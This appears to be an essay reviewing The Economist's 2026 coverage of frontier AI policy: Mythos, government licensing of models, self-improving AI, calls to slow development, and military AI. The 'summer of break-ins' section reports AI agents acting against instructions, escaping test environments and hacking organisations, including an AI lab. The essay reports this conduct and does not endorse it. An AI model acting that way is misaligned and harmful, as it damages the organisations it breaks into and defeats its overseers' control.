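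The strategic reason was national security. Mythos had unnerved officials who used to worry more about overregulation, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, summoned the biggest banks for urgent talks. The political reason was public anger. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would hurt job opportunities, opposition to data centres was surging, and attackers had twice targeted the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Economist considered some of this anger misplaced, because there was still little evidence of job losses and AI had little or nothing to do with rising electricity prices. It feared, as Minton Beddoes had at Davos, that the backlash would produce too much regulation.

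The Economist looked for precedents in the age of John D. Rockefeller and Henry Ford, when a few men grew immensely powerful. Governments eventually responded by breaking up Standard Oil, creating the Federal Reserve and later splitting AT&T. The paper calculated that the AI bosses were no more dominant than those industrialists. The parallels help to explain why governments confront rich companies, but they fit Mythos badly, because Standard Oil was dangerous for having too much of the market. Medicines are a closer comparison to Mythos, which was dangerous because of what it could do and would have been so even in the hands of a small firm.

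The Economist's tentative plan resembled the way governments treat medicines. Trusted users would get powerful new models early. Before a general release, the government could demand certification from industry-led bodies that had tested the model for different uses. In 2023 the paper had thought that models might one day need approval before release, and now they seemed to need it. The scheme would avoid the slow work of creating a new regulator. It would also let labs charge more and ration scarce computing power, and make it harder for China to copy the best models.

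The paper then listed many faults that seriously weakened the case for the idea. Limited releases would entrench the biggest labs and leave other firms without the tools to defend themselves. The scheme would invite lobbying, under what the paper called the most openly corrupt administration of modern times. Nobody could explain how to enforce the rules on open-source models, or what to do if defences took too long to build. Safety would eventually need international co-operation, "starting with China". In this leader, the paper therefore firmly supported government involvement but was only loosely committed to any particular form of it.

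### Models that build models

In early June Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human help. Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. The Economist's *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), published on June 7th, was more cautious, quoting Anthropic's wish for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. The article also ran under a milder headline, *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*.

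The Economist wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better model, which then builds a better one still. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to create its own successor without human involvement. The paper reported that no model could yet do this, but that models could build smaller models on their own.

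Its best example came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic. He built a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019 that had taken 168 hours to train on 32 advanced chips. His took three hours to train on eight, and months of further work cut that to just over two. In March he handed the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes within a week. The agent's improvements, such as choosing better starting values and widening the stretch of text the model could attend to, were not very original, but Karpathy, an unusually talented engineer, had missed them.

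The worry is that models will train other models, for goals set by models, with only other models to check that they are safe. Matt Clancy's point was that the work left to humans would slow progress, but the paper could now cite a warning from the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, that faster progress could soon clear such bottlenecks. The paper still expected limits for now, because labs need more data centres and must share the existing ones between research and paying customers. Models also learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Training in legal judgment or creative writing is harder to automate.

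The article also treated motives differently. In 2023 the paper had questioned Musk's commercial motives for backing a pause. The same suspicion applied to Anthropic, which was now the market leader and about to sell shares to the public. The Economist raised it but set it aside, because the company's leaders had worried about runaway AI for years and "seem sincere".

### America as gatekeeper

Five days later, on June 12th, the American government intervened more forcefully than the paper had suggested in April, ordering Anthropic to block foreigners from Mythos and from Fable, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone. Two days later The Economist criticised the order in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) and described America's closest allies as "shellshocked". Free-market critics objected too.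 The R Street Institute, a think-tank, pointed out in *The Fable Fiasco* that Trump's own executive order on frontier models had ruled out compulsory licensing, which the directive in effect imposed.

The Economist's leader of June 18th, *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026), considered the strategic significance of the same order. It argued that the American government had just shown it could decide who may use the world's most important technology, and that the many commentators who saw an "ignominious" peace deal with Iran as a sign of American decline could hardly be more wrong. In the leader's view, the government now controlled access to frontier models and to most compute, the chips and data centres on which they run. The print edition gave the leader a less admiring headline, "America's AI power grab".

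This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim in April that nationalisation would not work, partly because "computing power is a commodity". A government can't draw vast power from something that anyone can buy anywhere. The paper's June view of compute is more convincing, since a shortage of chips was one of the main things holding Chinese labs back, though power over the models themselves looks less durable.

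On June 26th OpenAI announced limits on access to its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently under government pressure. On June 30th the Commerce Department lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic adjusted its safeguards. The Economist mocked this supposedly voluntary system in *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, which likened seeking permission to release a model to tipping, another American custom that is voluntary only in name.

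### How to let the models out

The Economist set out its own position in early July in a leader, *America should not imprison frontier AI*. It accepted that Mythos and Sol were extraordinarily good at hacking and might eventually help bioterrorists. It also thought America was unlikely to stop licensing models now that it had started. But it opposed restricting access to them permanently.

The Economist argued that a permanent block would not work, because China's best models were only months behind America's and most of them were open-weight. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. Chinese labs might need longer to match Mythos, because they had fewer chips and American firms were trying to stop them from training on the outputs of American models. But The Economist thought this would delay them by a year at most. Even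 if America banned Chinese models and punished foreigners who used them, China's home market would keep their makers in business. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) likewise argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

The paper also thought a block would be undesirable. It wrote that societies adapt best to gradual improvements. If regulators held back several generations of models, it argued, the few people with access would acquire great power, and everybody else's abilities would jump suddenly when the models were released. This is a good argument against stockpiling finished models, but it doesn't apply to building powerful models more slowly, which Amodei would call for in September.

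Instead of a block, The Economist wanted to formalise what was already becoming normal practice, with an evaluation period followed by a staggered release that starts with trusted institutions. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate and then stand back. A body like those that police American finance and electricity, run by the industry and overseen by the government, would do the testing. It could draw on the labs, research groups and foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

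The Economist hoped America would work with its allies but doubted that Trump would give up so much power. It therefore advised other countries to build up their own AI industries and make sure that businesses could switch to non-American models in non-American data centres. It added in a mid-July follow-up, *How nations can secure artificial intelligence*, that large customers gain influence because American labs that need their money will lobby against protectionism. Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory chips and ASML's chipmaking machines give their countries leverage too. The weak point in the advice is the choice of substitute, because the paper thought it much wiser to depend on America than on China, yet many of the best models that a foreign company could run for itself were Chinese.

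The April and July leaders are largely consistent on policy. In both, the paper favoured testing before general release, early access for trusted users and a large role for industry bodies. Its praise in April for Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is also compatible with its opposition in July to permanent blocks, because Anthropic was only delaying release so that defences could be prepared.

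Its reasons were less consistent. In April it had warned that the scheme would favour insiders and invite lobbying. By July it wanted to give the industry a formal role in judging its own products, and the only safeguard it offered was oversight by the government it had called corrupt. The July leader dropped the case for co-operation with China, which the paper had treated as essential in April, and described China as a competitor and a risky supplier. It also did not answer the hardest question from April, about models that nobody can withdraw once they are published. If Chinese labs were at most a year from matching Mythos and kept publishing their models, no American release schedule would apply to those models. Staggered release would give banks and hospitals time to repair their software, but the paper did not explain what should happen if they needed longer.

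## The argument over slowing AI down, mid-July to December 2026

In late July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes interviewed Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. The interview covered many subjects, but the row that followed was about politics, according to The London Economic's *Toys out the pram! Elon Musk brands journalist 'a traitor'* (2026). She challenged him over false posts to his roughly 240m followers on X, and he admitted that he "might have got carried away" with politics. He then called her a traitor to the West and a "woke NPC", gamers' slang for a character with no mind of its own. Seven weeks later he was backing a slowdown in AI, and The Economist had to form a view on the idea.

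### A summer of break-ins

That summer AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into real organisations. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) described swarms of agents that acted against instructions, escaped supposedly secure environments, took control of internal systems and hacked into companies.

The Economist wrote in its mid-September cover leader that the industry's old warnings had become more credible now that agents had escaped their test environments, worked together and hacked organisations, including an AI lab. Infobae published the leader in Spanish as *¿Se puede detener la carrera armamentística de la IA?* (2026).

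The break-ins also weaken two of the paper's earlier reassurances. In 2023 it discounted stories about rogue AI partly because people could deny a machine energy, money and computing power, but an agent that can break into other people's computers may be able to take them without permission. In 2025 it noted that testers usually have to provoke bad behaviour, but these agents acted against their instructions.

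Between the break-ins and the September leader, The Economist asked in a leader of August 20th whether AIs could become conscious. Tryfonas Kaiserlidis (2026), who reported on it for the Greek news site iefimerida, thought it even more important to ask what will happen if people start to believe that AI feels, thinks and suffers as they do. That belief could cause trouble whether or not any machine is conscious. The Economist had wanted AI systems to have an off-switch since 2015, for example, and people who think a model can suffer may object to anyone switching it off.

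### Amodei's call

In early September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. He warned that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Hyams recounted. On Saturday September 12th Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, listed the three steps he proposed:

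- every company building frontier models should have outside evaluators embedded in it;
- companies in democracies should agree on common safety standards;
- democracies should co-ordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

In the introduction to a French translation in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, Puel (2026) asked whether Amodei had changed his position. At Davos in January, Amodei had doubted that anyone could enforce a joint slowdown with foreign rivals, and the third step still depends on solving that problem.

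Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reported that by Saturday night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei. Parekh wrote that the companies were offering to slow down while asking the government to enforce the slowdown for everyone. According to an Infobae headline the next day, all four bosses wanted to brake but each proposed something different. Anthropic's Jack Clark went further than Amodei and called for a compulsory "kill switch" in all AI software, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* (2026).

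Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. At a conference in San Francisco on September 15th he advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang has a clear interest in a faster race, which would use more of the chips he sells. The labs' interests are less clear. A slowdown that bound everyone might protect the leading labs from challengers, much as the paper had suspected in 2023 that a pause would help Musk's new company. But The Week reported that the warnings had caused technology stocks to fall sharply, which is bad for companies that hope to sell shares.

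### Feasible, but who would agree?

The Economist published its first long answer, *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be* (2026), on September 15th, and Hindustan Times reprinted it. The Economist judged safer AI technically feasible. The obstacle, it said, was conflict between American labs and the American authorities, and between America and China.

Alex Hern discussed the subject the next day on The Intelligence, the paper's daily news podcast. The episode, The Economist's *The end of the world is AI?* (2026), was about whether a pause in "breakneck development" was feasible. In 2023 the paper had called a pause both an over-reaction and unenforceable. The 2026 article and podcast concentrated on the second objection, whether anybody could make a slowdown happen.

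Others had the same doubt. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist quoted in The Week, worried more about character than incentives. She compared AI to a bull that escapes from a field and wreaks havoc, and said she would blame the farmer. The plan relied on the AI companies, which are the farmer in this comparison.

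One part of Amodei's plan needed no agreement between governments. Slashdot reported that Anthropic had committed to independent evaluators within days of the essay. Evaluators may learn more about what a lab is building, but having them does not require the lab to slow down.

### The cover leader and the lesson of Ukraine

In that week's cover leader, The Economist asked whether the AI arms race could be stopped. It began with two reasons for concern: people who work on AI were warning of catastrophe, even human extinction, and new technology was making the destruction of Ukraine worse. The paper thought these offered contradictory lessons about whether AI's rapid progress could or should be slowed.

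There were other arguments for slowing down besides the break-ins. Anthropic had caught people misusing its models, including Mali's intelligence services, which built a mass-surveillance system, and Houthi rebels in Yemen, who were believed to be developing software for ballistic missiles. Coxon's resignation post had received more than 170m views. AI was also improving faster than forecasters had expected. In May prediction markets gave AI less than a one-in-three chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem before 2030. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these famous mathematical problems on September 8th, which unsettled mathematicians.

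The paper noted that support for slowing down extended from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, to Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist. Donald Trump opposed it. The Week reported that he called the demand for guard-rails a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said that if China gained the advantage, nothing else would matter.

The Economist thought Bessent could cite Ukraine as evidence. Russia was attacking civilian infrastructure with its newest drones, which were faster than earlier ones and relayed information and orders to one another through a mesh network. Russia would soon have its own version of Musk's Starlink satellite network, making its long-range strikes more accurate. The paper concluded that even a small technological lead can make a difference in war.

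That is true of Ukraine, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models than it looks, because faster drones, better radio links and new satellites do not obviously depend on having the most capable general-purpose AI. A country could slow the training of its largest models and still improve its drones every month. The analogy would be much stronger if the most capable models were determining who wins battles.

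Bessent's objection also applies mainly to a slowdown by America alone. If both countries slowed down equally, America would keep whatever lead it had. But such a slowdown would be hard to verify, and each government would want proof that the other's labs had slowed. America might have some room to slow down even on its own. The paper had estimated in July that Chinese labs would need up to a year to match Mythos, and it had reported that they learned partly from the outputs of American models. If so, slowing American labs might also slow Chinese ones a little. But a lead of a year or less allows only a short delay, and the estimate is uncertain.

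Hyams, who used to run the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI guard-rails, rejected the race altogether. He wrote on September 22nd, days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI at the White House with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He argued that America and China should make safety a shared priority and that the real threat was acceleration, not China. The paper had considered such co-operation essential in April but left it out of its July leader.

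### War at machine speed

In early December the paper returned to the arms race in an article about armies that use AI. According to the Russian news outlet RBC (2026), the article warned that robotic military systems can make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies equipped with them could escalate out of control. Daryo's *The Economist Warns of Uncontrollable Wars Fueled by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the article also compared AI's potential military effect to that of nuclear technology and described the rules for its use as underdeveloped.

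The December argument complicates the lesson the paper drew from Ukraine in September, that a technological edge helps a country to win. The danger now came from speed itself, and it threatened both sides. An army that lets software choose its response may gain seconds over an enemy that waits for a general, but once both armies do so, neither has a general who can stop the exchange. America and China could therefore have a reason to agree on limits for military AI even if neither trusts what the other's labs report about their models. Such limits would not slow the labs, and they would be difficult to check, because it is far easier for an inspector to count missiles than to establish whether a person or a program will decide to fire them.
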